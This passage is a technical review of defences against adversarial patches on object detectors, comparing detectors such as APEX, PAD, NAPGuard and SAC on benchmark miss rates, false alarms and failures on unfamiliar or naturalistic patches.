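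A patch that blends into the background would still be hard to find at full size, because the windows covering it score much like those around it. Irregular outlines are mainly a problem for detectors designed for patches with straight edges or, like SAC, for square patches.

Wang and colleagues built a detector called APEX to deal with all three cases, without any training on patches. It first runs an object detector with a confidence threshold of 0.1 instead of the usual 0.5 or so. A hiding attack pushes the score for a person below the usual threshold but seldom to zero, so a threshold of 0.1 often still gives a rough box around the person. APEX merges overlapping boxes, discards those smaller than 16 by 16 pixels, and searches each remaining crop separately, so it skips most of a cluttered scene such as a market.

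Within each crop, APEX computes two heat maps.

- The blur map comes from a blurred copy of the crop. Blurring wipes out much of the fine texture of natural surfaces, while the colour blocks of a patch tend to survive. APEX measures the mutual information between neighbouring windows of this copy and multiplies the result by a factor between 1 and 1.5, which rises with the local entropy. The reason for the factor is that mutual information can never exceed the entropy of either window, so a blank wall scores low without any patch.
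- The boundary map records where the direction or strength of the gradients changes abruptly, at three image scales.

APEX averages the two maps and keeps the 15% of pixels with the highest values. The Segment Anything Model then divides the picture into segments, and APEX treats a segment as a patch if the kept pixels cover more than 70% of it. Finally, it enlarges the mask slightly and repaints the area with LaMa, an image-repair network.

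Under these rules, APEX never examines a patch if the protected person gets no box even at a threshold of 0.1 and no other box happens to cover the patch. In a preliminary test with YOLOv3, boxes at this threshold found 96.84% of the people in INRIA-Person but only 80.88% of those in COCO. Lowering the threshold to 0.025 raised the COCO figure to 93.59% but required more processing.

A segment can also be too large to qualify. APEX keeps at most 15% of the pixels in a crop, and these must cover 70% of a segment, so the segment can't be larger than about 21% of the crop. A large patch on a tightly cropped person could exceed that limit, although the segmenter might divide it into smaller pieces that do qualify.

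### What APEX found and what it flagged by mistake

Wang and colleagues tested APEX on people in INRIA-Person, COCO and FLIR, a set of infrared images, with eight kinds of patch and five protected models. They chose the main settings by trying 625 combinations. The table gives the share of patches that each detector located with an IoU above 0.5. (Their definition speaks of the share of predicted masks, which would be precision, but they call the figure recall and use it that way.)

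| Patch | Type | SAC | Jedi | PAD | APEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | noise-like | 28.47% | 39.54% | 60.39% | 78.63% |
| AdvPatch | noise-like | 37.78% | 48.18% | 68.94% | 82.42% |
| TC-EGA | noise-like | 26.54% | 37.99% | 65.37% | 74.55% |
| GNAP | naturalistic | 9.57% | 8.45% | 48.24% | 71.31% |
| DM-NAP | naturalistic | 6.32% | 4.91% | 47.73% | 67.84% |
| LAP | naturalistic | 1.42% | 5.68% | 39.98% | 62.33% |
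| Bulb | infrared | 19.54% | 27.44% | 50.56% | 70.65% |
| QR Code | infrared | 15.79% | 19.28% | 45.37% | 66.38% |

APEX leads in every row, but it still misses or misplaces between 18% and 38% of the patches. Its gains in locating patches also brought smaller gains in protection. With Faster R-CNN as the protected model, APEX located 13 percentage points more of the AdvPatch patches than PAD did, but the AP was only about 3 points higher (88.46 with APEX and 85.49 with PAD).

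Jedi's 48% for AdvPatch is far below the 93% that Tarchoun and colleagues reported for the same attack method on indoor recordings. Busier photographs may be part of the reason, but differences in patch size or in the settings each team used may also contribute.

Wang and colleagues switched off the parts of APEX one at a time to see what each contributes. The results for the full system match those for AdvPatch, DM-NAP and QR Code, so each column probably represents a single attack. Each cell gives recall followed by the false-positive rate.

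| | Noise-like | Naturalistic | Infrared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full APEX | 82.42% / 5.63% | 67.84% / 11.45% | 66.38% / 19.46% |
| Without cropping | 75.66% / 7.92% | 62.74% / 15.44% | 62.55% / 18.29% |
| Without the blur map | 61.90% / 1.31% | 53.64% / 5.97% | 60.12% / 12.59% |
| Without the boundary map | 93.72% / 23.97% | 76.22% / 32.81% | 68.23% / 35.89% |

Cropping is the part designed to prevent signal dilution, but it adds only 4 to 7 points of recall. For two of the three types, the blur map adds far more. This suggests that dilution by the wider scene accounts for only some of the misses.

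In all three columns, APEX finds more patches without the boundary map, even though Wang and colleagues added the map to find patches that resemble their background but have sharp or irregular outlines. The map removes false positives, but it also removes some real patches. The operator of the invented market camera faces the same trade-off.

Wang and colleagues count an image as a false positive when the wrongly marked area exceeds a set share of the image, and they tried limits of 1%, 3% and 5%. APEX often exceeded the 1% limit but exceeded the other two much less often, and they judge its balance of recall and false positives better than that of SAC and Jedi. But 1% of a 416 by 416 pixel image is about 1,730 pixels, which is more than a whole 32 by 32 patch, so APEX could erase and repaint an object the size of that patch without it counting as an error. The images also contain patches,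 so the false positive rate doesn't measure how often clean images would set off an alarm.

### The three hard cases

For each hard case, Wang and colleagues assembled a separate test set.

- The tiny patches cover less than 32 by 32 pixels.
- The irregular patches are three flower-shaped designs made with LAP.
- The background-coherent set contains patches and backgrounds that both have an entropy above 7.0 and an edge density above 0.18.

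APEX located substantially more patches than SAC, Jedi and PAD in all three sets, and SAC failed completely.

The last set tests clutter more than coherence. A noisy red patch in front of green ivy would meet both conditions without looking anything like the ivy, but a smooth grey patch that blends perfectly into a smooth grey coat would not. The flower-shaped patches are also naturalistic, so a detector might miss them because of their content rather than their outline.

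Wang and colleagues also pasted AdvPatch patches onto people in PeopleArt, a set of 1,529 abstract and stylised paintings, many of which have brushwork that resembles a patch. APEX located 78.41% of the patches, only four points fewer than in photographs, but its false-positive rate was 27.52%, compared with 5.63% for the same attack in the earlier test. The busy background increased false alarms far more than misses. The attack succeeded in 17.65% of cases with APEX, down from 71.52% without a defence.

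The APEX paper lists four failure cases: paintings, near darkness, infrared images with too much blur, and patches shaped like the object they are meant to hide. It adds that the method's hand-chosen settings may need adjusting in complicated real environments. APEX is also too slow for most live cameras, taking 7 to 9 seconds per image, including repainting, on one high-end graphics card and 1.2 seconds on eight.

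### Larger patches are easier to find and harder to defend against

In the benchmark *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, defences located larger patches better, as measured by SmIoU, but protected people from them less well. This may be because larger patches are stronger attacks. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2020), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, found that attacks on YOLOv2 succeeded less often as the patch shrank. A small patch that a detector misses may therefore do no damage, while a large one can do damage even when the detector finds most of it. For example, a mask that covers 90% of a 100 by 100 pixel patch leaves 1,000 pixels visible, more than the 900 in a whole 30 by 30 patch, although a leftover strip is unlikely to work as well as a complete small patch. Removing a large patch also erases more of the person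 beneath it.

For the physical test in the same benchmark, Zheng and colleagues printed 30 patches and photographed them with a phone at 3, 6 and 9 metres, at angles from −90° to 90° and at five levels of light, producing 540 frames in total. That is an average of 18 frames per patch, too few to cover every combination of distance and light at even two angles.

- With distance, the attacks grew weaker, and the AP for people rose from 60% to 85%.
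- Defences did worst when the patch roughly faced the camera, within 30° on either side, where the AP was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles.
- In brighter light, the attacks weakened and the defences improved.

Protection was worst when the patch was close and faced the camera, probably because a patch attacks most effectively in that position, even though it should also be easiest to see there. The test measured average precision (AP) for detecting people, so it doesn't show at which distance or angle the detectors missed the most patches.

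PAD, one of the best defences on digital images, did worse than many others in this test. It found and removed the patches but often marked people as patches too. Wang and colleagues saw the same thing in their own physical test, in which volunteers wore a printed patch 28 centimetres wide. At 3 metres, attacks on the five models tested with PAD succeeded 19% to 23% of the time without a defence and 8% to 11% with PAD.

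Jedi did much better when volunteers stood in a hallway in plain white shirts, the sort of scene in which an entropy detector should do well. It lowered the rate to between 0.9% and 2.1%, about as low as APEX, although it had done much worse than APEX on digital photographs. The plain background did not help SAC, whose results were identical to those without any defence.

### Has anyone varied clutter alone?

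Clutter, small patch size, blur and distance all lead to misses, but in different ways. Clutter raises the scores of the background. A smaller patch gives the detector fewer pixels. Blur lowers the patch's score by removing fine detail. Moving the camera three times as far away shrinks the patch to a ninth of its area in the image. It also brings more background into view and often blurs the patch, so a test of distance combines these effects.

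| Test | What changed | What makes it hard to attribute misses to clutter |
|---|---|---|
| Jedi on CASIA and INRIA-Person | Indoor or outdoor scenes | People, cameras and, in the location test, patches also differ |
| APEX on background-coherent patches | Entropy and edges of patch and background | Selection by the patch's own entropy as well |
| APEX on paintings | Photographs or paintings | Object detectors also find fewer painted people |
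| APEX at 1 and 3 metres | Distance | Size, blur and visible background change together |
| APDE, patch size | Size of the patch | Strength of the attack changes too |
| APDE, physical test | Distance, angle and light | Measures AP for people, not misses |

None of these isolates the effect of clutter. A small clothing test by Wang and colleagues comes closest, because it changed the texture right beside the patch. With APEX running, attacks succeeded in 3.95% of cases on black clothing, 6.28% on stripes and 6.97% on checks, compared with 1.86% on a plain white shirt in what appears to be the same setting. Wang and colleagues call the effect limited, but the rate on checks is more than three times the rate on white. Cropping cannot remove the checks, because they are inside the crop. The results are consistent with more missed patches, but Wang and colleagues don't report success rates without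 APEX for each garment, so the patch may simply have worked better on checks.

To test whether clutter itself causes misses, researchers could keep the patch, its size in pixels and its position on the same person fixed while increasing the entropy of the background. They would then count the misses at a constant false-alarm rate, measured on copies of the same scenes without the patch.

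## Why do detectors miss patches unlike those they were trained on?

Some detectors learn what patches look like from examples, and they may miss a patch that resembles none of those examples, even if the patch is large and the scene is plain.

Researchers train such a detector on images in which they know the position of every patch, adjusting the network to reduce the errors in its predicted positions. These errors do not depend on what a patch does to the protected model, so the network can rely on any visible feature that separates the training patches from the rest of the images. If every training patch is a square of swirling, saturated colour, the network can find them all by looking for swirls. It can then miss a naturalistic patch that looks like a dog, because that patch has no swirls. The training photographs may also contain real dogs, which count as background, so training penalises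 flagging them.

### One familiar patch and nine unfamiliar ones

In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) measured how much detection depends on having seen a patch in training, using ten patches from one published collection. They pasted each patch onto 2,000 photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 from COCO, and set aside the same number of clean photographs. Their detectors decide only whether an image contains a patch, not where it is. A pretrained network turns the image into a list of numbers, which a simple classifier uses to label the image "clean" or "patched". They trained each detector on clean images and images with one of the ten patches, then tested it on new images with either that patch or one of the other nine.

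The pretrained network was either VGG16, which describes an image using small local patterns, or ViT, a vision transformer, which cuts the image into tiles and relates every tile to all the others. VGG16 did best on the familiar patch, with an accuracy of about 99% on both sets of photographs, COCO and ImageNet. ViT with a linear classifier did best on unfamiliar patches, with 80% on COCO and 77% on ImageNet. VGG16 with the same classifier averaged about 71% and 69%.

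These accuracies understate how many patches the detectors missed. Both tests use the same clean photographs, so each detector makes the same number of false alarms in both, and the whole drop in accuracy comes from missed patches. On COCO, the accuracy of ViT with the linear classifier fell from about 97% to 80%. If clean and patched images count equally toward accuracy, that drop means it missed about 34 more of every 100 patches.

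VGG16's description may keep more of a patch's exact texture, which would identify a familiar patch almost perfectly but help less with a new one, though Kumar and Agarwal don't test this. ViT's average on unfamiliar patches in COCO also ranged from 73% to 86%, depending on which patch it had trained on.

They then added three kinds of random noise to the test images, which hurt detection much less than an unfamiliar patch did. VGG16 with the linear classifier lost two to three points on familiar patches, and ViT lost about six on unfamiliar ones. Changing the colours and geometry of the training images barely helped with unfamiliar patches, raising accuracy from 85% to 86% for a detector trained on one of the better patches.

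Training on a single patch is a harsh test, and most real detectors are trained on more varied patches. But the ten patches are similar to each other, since all were optimised against the same three classifiers. A patch from a different attack method could be even harder to detect.

An older experiment shows that some new patches are much harder to detect than others. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, made 24 patches to hide vehicles in drone photographs and trained a patch detector on ten of them. He measured its F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. The ten training patches averaged 0.75 and 12 of the 14 others averaged 0.73, so the detector did almost as well on most new patches as on those it had trained on. The remaining two, both black and white, scored 0.13 and 0.12.

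Van Etten suspects that the detector missed these two patches because the training patches were in colour. However, two of the training patches have "gray" in their names, and the detector found both easily. The best evidence for his explanation is a pair of opaque patches that were not used in training and have the same relative size and attack objective. The detector scored 0.80 on the coloured one and 0.13 on the black-and-white one, though their patterns also differ.

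### Results by attack in APDE

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, the study behind the APDE benchmark, gives results for five attacks. T-SEA, AdvPatch and TC-EGA produce abstract patterns, while GNAP and DM-NAP produce pictures of dogs. The table shows the AP for detecting people when no defence is used, and then each patch detector's SmIoU, the pooled overlap between its masks and the real patches.

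| Attack | Person AP, no defence | SAC | Ad-YOLO | NAPGuard | PAD | DIFFender | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 36.57 | 21.22 | 22.39 | 77.18 | 23.88 | 8.40 | 18.05 |
| AdvPatch | 33.89 | 20.92 | 17.85 | 65.18 | 21.35 | 8.34 | 20.80 |
| TC-EGA | 44.41 | 31.84 | 35.90 | 49.23 | 21.38 | 11.87 | 43.79 |
| GNAP | 73.48 | 0.07 | 4.61 | 10.59 | 25.45 | 13.80 | 38.86 |
| DM-NAP | 71.23 | 1.32 | 1.84 | 35.01 | 18.60 | 7.74 | 13.04 |

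SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard were all trained on example patches, and all do far worse on GNAP than on AdvPatch. The other three detectors do better on GNAP, so its patches are not especially hard to locate. This is good evidence that the training examples cause the gap. A fixed cue can also fail on naturalistic patches that lack it, as Jedi's entropy cue did in the tests of APEX.

NAPGuard's low score on GNAP is surprising, because its training data included GNAP dogs. Zheng and colleagues trained it on GAP, the dataset that Wu and colleagues built for the purpose. Only seven of GAP's 25 patches appear in the training set, five from T-SEA and two from GNAP. Based on the image counts in Wu and colleagues' supplement, about 92% of the training images carry a T-SEA patch and 8% a GNAP dog. When Wu and colleagues tested NAPGuard, its AP for patches was 95 on one of those dogs and 99 on the other.

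NAPGuard may have learned those two dogs rather than naturalistic patches in general, since the GNAP patches in APDE are new dogs, one made against each of 11 protected models. The measures also differ, because AP includes low-confidence flags and a mask made at a single threshold leaves them out. Image preparation could also matter. In GAP, Wu and colleagues resized the images with naturalistic patches to a square but padded the others, and they used different patch scales for different attacks. The network could have learned to associate dogs with resized images.

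### NAPGuard and high frequencies

Wu and colleagues designed NAPGuard around the theory that naturalistic patches are hard to detect because their high frequencies resemble those of their surroundings. High frequencies are the rapid changes in brightness that form an image's edges and fine texture, while low frequencies are the slow changes that form its broad areas of light and dark. Earlier research on attacks that change every pixel slightly had placed most of the harmful signal in the high frequencies, and Wu and colleagues assume that the same is true of patches.

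Their training method makes the patch and its surroundings more alike on purpose. For each training image $x$, they compute a sharpened copy

$$G(x) = x - \nabla^2 x$$

where $\nabla^2$ is the Laplacian, which compares each pixel with its neighbours. It is near zero in smooth areas and large at edges, so subtracting it exaggerates fine detail throughout the image. The network then trains on the combined loss

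$$(1-\alpha)L_d + \alpha L_a + \beta L_p$$

Here $L_d$ is the ordinary detection loss on the original image, $L_a$ is the same loss on the sharpened copy, and $L_p$ is the mean squared difference between the network's internal features for the two images. Wu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.4 and $\beta$ to 10.

NAPGuard chooses which regions to blur at inference by removing the high frequencies from a copy of the image and selecting the pixels whose remaining values are more than two standard deviations above the mean.

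On patches from three naturalistic attacks (GNAP, DM-NAP and LAP), NAPGuard had an average AP of about 91, compared with about 53 for a plain detector trained on the same images. Nearly all the gain came from the training method, which alone raised the AP on the whole test set from 76.84 to 91.89. Blurring alone raised it only to 77.19. With a small network, YOLOv3-tiny, as the base, the average AP for naturalistic patches rose by only 2.6 points.

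These gains are weak evidence for the theory about frequencies. Sharpened copies add variety to the training set, which could help with any unfamiliar patch. NAPGuard also raised the AP from 60 to 92 on AdvCloak, an abstract pattern. The plain detector had a higher AP on GNAP's naturalistic patches (68) than on the abstract AdvTshirt (42), so abstract patches could also be hard for it to detect.

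Wu and colleagues also sorted GAP's test patches into three levels by how well the plain detector found them. They report that NAPGuard reaches an AP of about 84 on the middle level and 88 on the hardest. Byrd Victorica and colleagues instead measured how often NAPGuard raised an alarm, and found that it did so clearly less often on the hardest level than on the middle one. Their own detector, SpaNN, which depends less on a patch's appearance, was largely unaffected.

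### Frequency or distribution?

Zheng and colleagues dispute the frequency explanation. Wu and colleagues had compared the frequencies of images with AdvPatch, images with GNAP and clean images. Zheng and colleagues plotted histograms for all five attacks in the table above and found little difference in high frequencies between the naturalistic patches and the others. They argue that naturalistic patches come from a different data distribution, so as a group they look unlike the patches detectors usually train on.

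To measure this, they used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard way to compare two sets of images. A pretrained classifier called Inception turns every image into a list of features. FID summarises each set by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of those lists and computes

$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

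where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance is zero if the two sets have the same mean and covariance, and it grows as they become less alike.

NAPGuard was trained mostly on T-SEA patches, so an attack's distance from T-SEA is a reasonable proxy for how much it differs from the training data. The supplement by Zheng and colleagues gives these distances for patches made against three protected models, including DDETR, a transformer-based object detector.

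| Protected model | AdvPatch | TC-EGA | GNAP | DM-NAP | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDETR | 61 | 97 | 119 | 107 | 94 |
| Faster R-CNN | 57 | 75 | 149 | 155 | 102 |
| YOLOv2 | 63 | 163 | 90 | 184 | 68 |

For DDETR and Faster R-CNN, the abstract patches are closer to T-SEA than the dogs are, as Zheng and colleagues' explanation requires. But for YOLOv2, the abstract pattern TC-EGA is far from T-SEA, and GNAP is fairly close.

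Zheng and colleagues point out that TC-EGA patches, the exception, also get past NAPGuard and Ad-YOLO. With NAPGuard protecting YOLOv2, the AP for people was 73 under T-SEA and 68 under AdvPatch, but only 47 under TC-EGA. This supports their explanation, because TC-EGA's abstract patch lies far from the others and is also the one NAPGuard handles badly. But the AP also depends on how strong each attack is.

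The GNAP patches made against YOLOv2 would be a better test. They are naturalistic but close to T-SEA by FID, so if distance is what matters, NAPGuard should find them more easily than the GNAP patches made against Faster R-CNN. The comparison by attack gives only one SmIoU for GNAP, so we can't tell whether it does.

FID also can't rule out the frequency explanation, because it measures how far apart two sets are without identifying the features that separate them, and fine texture may be one of those features. The histograms are limited too, because they discard the position of the detail. Two patches with the same overall mix of frequencies can look completely different, and a detector could tell them apart by how the detail is arranged.

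For Faster R-CNN, GNAP's dog patches were farther from clean images than AdvPatch's abstract pattern, with distances of 159 and 91. This result counts against the idea that detectors miss the dogs because they look like ordinary scenery.

Neither group ran a direct test, which would mean changing the fine detail of a dog patch, leaving the rest of the picture alone, and checking whether a trained detector starts to find it.

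### Retraining on more kinds of patch

Zheng and colleagues retrained three detectors on APDE. They left AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, two attacks that make patterns for clothing, out of the training data to test how well the detectors handled patches from unfamiliar methods. The table gives the average precision (AP) for people.

| Detector | AdvCloak, before | AdvCloak, after | AdvTshirt, before | AdvTshirt, after |
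|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4.17 | 71.29 | 34.27 | 64.47 |
| Ad-YOLO | 18.29 | 22.36 | 8.19 | 37.53 |
| NAPGuard | 52.21 | 73.16 | 50.21 | 70.89 |

SAC went from almost useless against AdvCloak to nearly as good as NAPGuard. The patches were the same before and after, so differences in attack strength can't explain the gains.

Training on more varied examples hardly improved Ad-YOLO's results on AdvCloak, so variety is not always enough. Ad-YOLO uses the same network to recognise ordinary objects and patches, which may leave less capacity for patches. Wu and colleagues blame this design for an earlier result, in which their version of Ad-YOLO averaged an AP of 31 on naturalistic patches, while a detector with "patch" as its only class averaged more than 50.

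Zheng and colleagues report an average gain of 15.09 points from retraining across seven attacks, five of which were in the new training data. The average gain was about 29 points on the two held-out attacks and 10 on the other five, partly because the detectors had started low on the held-out ones. SAC's gain on AdvCloak accounts for more than a third of the total gain on held-out attacks.

When training included the attacks, the AP under DM-NAP rose from 71 to 86 with NAPGuard and from 69 to 76 with SAC. Only the training examples had changed, not the patches' high frequencies, which favours the training-data explanation, although a patch that blends into its surroundings might still take more examples to learn. The sizes of the training and test sets also suggest that the same patches appeared in both, on different photographs, which would make this an easier test than one with a new dog.

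More training data can also make a detector worse. In the supplement by Zheng and colleagues, retraining on APRICOT's photographs lowered AP under AdvCloak from 52 to 44 for NAPGuard and from 18 to 14 for Ad-YOLO. The detectors may have learned little from APRICOT's small patches about a large pattern on a person's body. Retraining SAC on GAP, however, raised its AP from 4 to 63, which was most of the gain it got from the much larger APDE.

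### Shape and size

A detector may also learn the shapes of its training patches. SAC's completion step assumes that patches are square, and NAPGuard draws rectangular boxes and was trained only on rectangular patches. Zheng and colleagues tested defences against patches of five shapes, again measuring the AP for people.

| Attack | Shape | SAC | NAPGuard | PAD | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
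| T-SEA | square | 48.89 | 78.54 | 79.85 | 81.94 |
| AdvCloak | rectangle | 4.17 | 52.21 | 59.04 | 64.14 |
| AdvSticker | circle | 40.42 | 75.49 | 78.58 | 83.12 |
| UPC | dog | 52.36 | 74.09 | 84.19 | 82.83 |
| LAP | cartoon figure | 54.20 | 77.36 | 85.28 | 83.42 |

According to the caption in their supplement, a lower AP means a better defence here. This seems to be a mistake, because their text describes NutNet and PAD as robust across all the shapes, and those two have the highest scores. The caption for their results on appearing attacks uses the same wording correctly.

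NAPGuard scores by far its lowest on the rectangular patch, although Zheng and colleagues conclude that it does worse on irregular shapes than on squares and rectangles. All four detectors in the table do worst on the rectangle, including PAD and NutNet, which need no examples of patches, so AdvCloak, the attack that produced it, is probably just strong. Since each shape comes from a different attack, the results don't separate the effect of the outline from that of the pattern inside it. Testing one pattern cut into several shapes would separate them.

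Detectors can also fail on patches of an unfamiliar size. Every image in GAP is 416 by 416 pixels. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested NAPGuard on patches made against YOLOv2. Its AP for patches was 99.46 on INRIA-Person, but 43 to 58 on four other datasets, which contain high-resolution images. NAPGuard often drew boxes that were too small, or none at all. The paper attributes this to small objects, though the scenes also differ.

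### How harmful are the patches that detectors miss?

The naturalistic patches in APDE are weak attacks. GNAP lowered the AP for people only from nearly 93 to 73, whereas AdvPatch lowered it to 34. Missing every GNAP patch therefore lowers the AP for people by at most about 20 points. These patches are probably weak because the attacker can only choose among pictures that a generative model produces, which seldom include the most damaging pattern.

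*DynamicPAE* (2024) presents an attack with an adjustable balance between strength and stealth. NAPGuard scored an AP of 0.95 on patches made at the attack's most aggressive setting. It scored 0.66 on naturalistic patches made with a generative adversarial network (GAN), the type of image generator behind GNAP. But it also scored only 0.71 on T-SEA, which is neither naturalistic nor weak.

In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of printed naturalistic patches. They attached pictures of a peacock, a dog and a bear to a stop sign in front of a small research car. The pictures had been optimised against one version of YOLOv5, and the car ran a smaller version. They varied the size and position of the patch and placed the sign at five distances from 0.30 to 0.90 metres.

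At 0.30 metres, the car's detector recognised the clean sign with a confidence of 0.78, and the large patches lowered this by between 0.32 and 0.36. At 0.45 metres and beyond, most effects were modest, and at 0.90 metres the naturalistic patches lowered the confidence by at most 0.02. The study did not include a patch detector, and a drop in confidence doesn't necessarily mean the car would have missed the sign.

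Plain white and black squares did some of the same damage by covering part of the sign. At 0.30 metres, the large squares lowered the confidence by 0.27 and 0.23, and at 0.60 metres the large black square did more damage than any naturalistic patch. The clearest evidence of an adversarial effect came from the small patches at 0.30 metres, where the naturalistic patches lowered the confidence by 0.13 to 0.22 and the squares did not lower it at all.

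An unfamiliar patch that doesn't have to look natural can be both hard to detect and strong. With the original SAC in place, AP for people was only 4 under AdvCloak. Van Etten's patch detector scored 0.13 on the black-and-white patch, which was also the most effective of his 24 at hiding vehicles. It lowered the vehicle detector's average F1 from 0.55 to 0.25.

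## Which ordinary objects are flagged as patches, and why?

The objects usually reported as false alarms are colourful and have a lot of texture. Braunegg and colleagues found this in 2019, when they trained patch detectors for the APRICOT photographs and looked through the highest-scoring false alarms.

APRICOT has no training photographs, so the researchers made training images by pasting patches of several shapes onto COCO pictures at random positions, sizes and angles. Two of their three sets contained adversarial patches, one with patterns of varying intensity and the other with only the most intense. The third contained squares and other shapes of Gaussian noise, not optimised to fool any model. With each set, they trained one version of Faster R-CNN to find only patches and another to find both patches and the ordinary objects labelled in COCO. The table gives the AP for patches and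 the recall on APRICOT, both at an IoU of 0.5.

| Training patches | AP, patches only | AP, patches and objects | Recall, patches only | Recall, patches and objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, intense | 0.739 | 0.943 | 0.885 | 0.981 |
| Adversarial, varied | 0.615 | 0.937 | 0.805 | 0.976 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.478 | 0.936 | 0.742 | 0.979 |

With the intense patches, training the detector to recognize ordinary objects as well as patches raised the AP from 0.739 to 0.943. Braunegg and colleagues infer that such a detector raises fewer false alarms, but part of the gain came from finding more patches, since recall also rose. Dividing AP by recall roughly separates the two effects, because it gives the mean precision over the patches the detector found. This rose from 0.84 to 0.96, so the average share of false flags fell from about 16% to 4%. For the noise-trained detectors, that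 share fell from about 36% to 4%.

The bottom row shows which cues the detectors used. A detector trained on noise instead of adversarial patterns did almost as well as the best one when it was also trained on ordinary objects. Braunegg and colleagues conclude that shape, colour and strong texture are enough to find APRICOT's patches. A kite or a patterned bag can have all three. The adversarial pattern did help the detectors trained only on patches, whose AP was 0.739 with it and 0.478 with noise.

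Foliage also caused false alarms in a different experiment on the same photographs. Braunegg and colleagues trained an autoencoder on ordinary COCO pictures, cut into windows of 32 by 32 pixels, and scored each window by how badly the network rebuilt it. The score separated patches from background well, but leaves and other fine natural textures also scored high. They tried a second score, based on how unusual the autoencoder's compressed code was, but it worked poorly. They infer that the useful signal is in the detail the code omits, and the code omits a lot of detail from leaves too.

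### Why false alarms can score so high

A trained detector's score measures how much a region resembles its training patches, compared with everything else it saw in training. For a region that looks like $x$, the usual training loss pushes the score towards

$$s(x) \approx \frac{N_{\text{patch}}(x)}{N_{\text{patch}}(x) + N_{\text{other}}(x)}$$

where $N_{\text{patch}}(x)$ is the number of training patches that look like $x$ to the network, and $N_{\text{other}}(x)$ is the number of harmless regions that do.

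Suppose the training images contain 980 patches and 20 posters, all of them bright, busy rectangles that the network cannot distinguish. The best score for any such rectangle is then 0.98, because 98% of them are patches, so a detector that gives a poster 0.98 is working as trained. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would leave this false alarm in place and remove real patches with lower scores.

The formula does not depend on whether an object harms a model. In the APRICOT experiment, detectors trained on Gaussian squares learned to flag them with confidence, even though the squares did no damage to any model. By the definition of an adversarial patch, those flags would all be false alarms.

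Adding more harmless look-alikes to the training images can reduce these false alarms. If the network can find a feature that separates posters from patches, posters will score low and patches will still score high. Otherwise, raising the number of posters in the example from 20 to 980 lowers the score for any bright rectangle to 0.5, so the detector flags fewer posters but also misses more real patches.

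Joint training on COCO gives the detector labelled examples of some of these look-alikes. A detector trained only on patches may treat a kite as background, and Faster R-CNN trains on only a sample of the background regions in each picture, so training may skip the kite. A detector trained to label kites, umbrellas and books must learn to distinguish them from patches. But COCO's 80 object classes don't include posters, logos or patterned fabric, so the detector gets no labels for some of the most likely look-alikes in a street.

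### People, faces and shop windows

Detectors that need no example patches make different mistakes. PAD, one such detector, often marked people as patches in the physical test in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. Zheng and colleagues don't explain why, but the way PAD works suggests some reasons.

PAD sets its threshold at the 80th percentile of the scores in each image, so a fifth of the pixels always pass, even in a clean image. If a patch fills 2% of the picture, at least nine tenths of the pixels that pass belong to something else. In their paper on PAD, Jing and colleagues say that the pixels that pass in clean images are usually scattered, and that a clean-up step erodes them. But the face, hair and clothes of a person close to the camera can form one large, connected region. The Segment Anything Model then outlines the person, and if more than half of the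 outlined area passed the threshold, PAD removes all of it.

Printing can also weaken PAD's recompression cue, because a printed patch and the scene around it pass through the same camera and compression. Jing and colleagues observe that PAD then depends more on the mutual information between neighbouring windows. This cue may also flag ordinary objects that differ from their surroundings, such as a man in an orange jacket in front of a hedge.

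The published formula for mutual information gives the highest values to the windows that share the most information with their neighbours. PAD keeps the highest values, although its stated principle requires keeping the windows that share the least. Unless the program inverts the map first, PAD would favour busy windows, which have more information to share, and faces and patterned clothes would stand out from road and sky just because they are busier.

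Jing and colleagues ran their own physical test on 1,100 photographs of people holding printed patches, and PAD did better than Jedi and SAC. They selected photographs in which the attacks worked relatively well, and measured how well YOLOv8n found the people but not what else PAD had erased.

*False Positives Matter* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with PAD, argues that most false alarms occur because the detector lacks semantic understanding, meaning that it can't recognise what an object is. The paper shows street scenes in which PAD, Jedi and NutNet find the patches on pedestrians but also delete faces and shop windows. An object detector may still recognise a person without a face, so the detection score for pedestrians can stay high even when the picture would be useless for identifying a witness.

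The supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* also names NutNet and LGS as prone to flagging background as patches. LGS reacts to steep gradients, such as those in lettering and railings. NutNet's autoencoder is likely to have the same trouble with foliage as the one Braunegg and colleagues trained.

### Small objects and the transplant test

A detector can test what a suspicious region does to the protected model instead of judging how the region looks. *Jujutsu* (Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023) does this for classifiers. It relies on the fact that the usual adversarial patch has to work on any picture, so a patch that forces the label "toaster" in one photograph should do the same in another.

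Jujutsu computes a saliency map, which shows how strongly a small change to each pixel would affect the predicted label. It smooths the map so that a single stray pixel can't dominate, then draws a box covering about 20% of the image around the highest point. Jujutsu copies the contents of the box into two clean photographs that the attacker has never seen, placing them where the saliency is lowest. If the classifier gives both altered photographs the same label as the original image, Jujutsu raises an alarm.

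The placement matters because the copied region can cover the subject of the second photograph. In one example, Chen and colleagues pasted a harmless region at a random spot, and the classifier labeled both pictures "sloth bear", which caused a false alarm. When they pasted the region in the least salient part of the second photograph instead, the labels differed and there was no false alarm.

Across four datasets, Jujutsu detected about 96% of images attacked with patches that filled 5% to 7% of the picture. It raised a false alarm on 3.33% of the same images without a patch, though this rate varied greatly by dataset.

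| Dataset | Contents | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | ten kinds of object | 8.1% to 9.2% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 kinds of object | 3.8% to 4.2% |
| Place365 | scenes, such as patios and restaurants | 0.5% to 0.6% |
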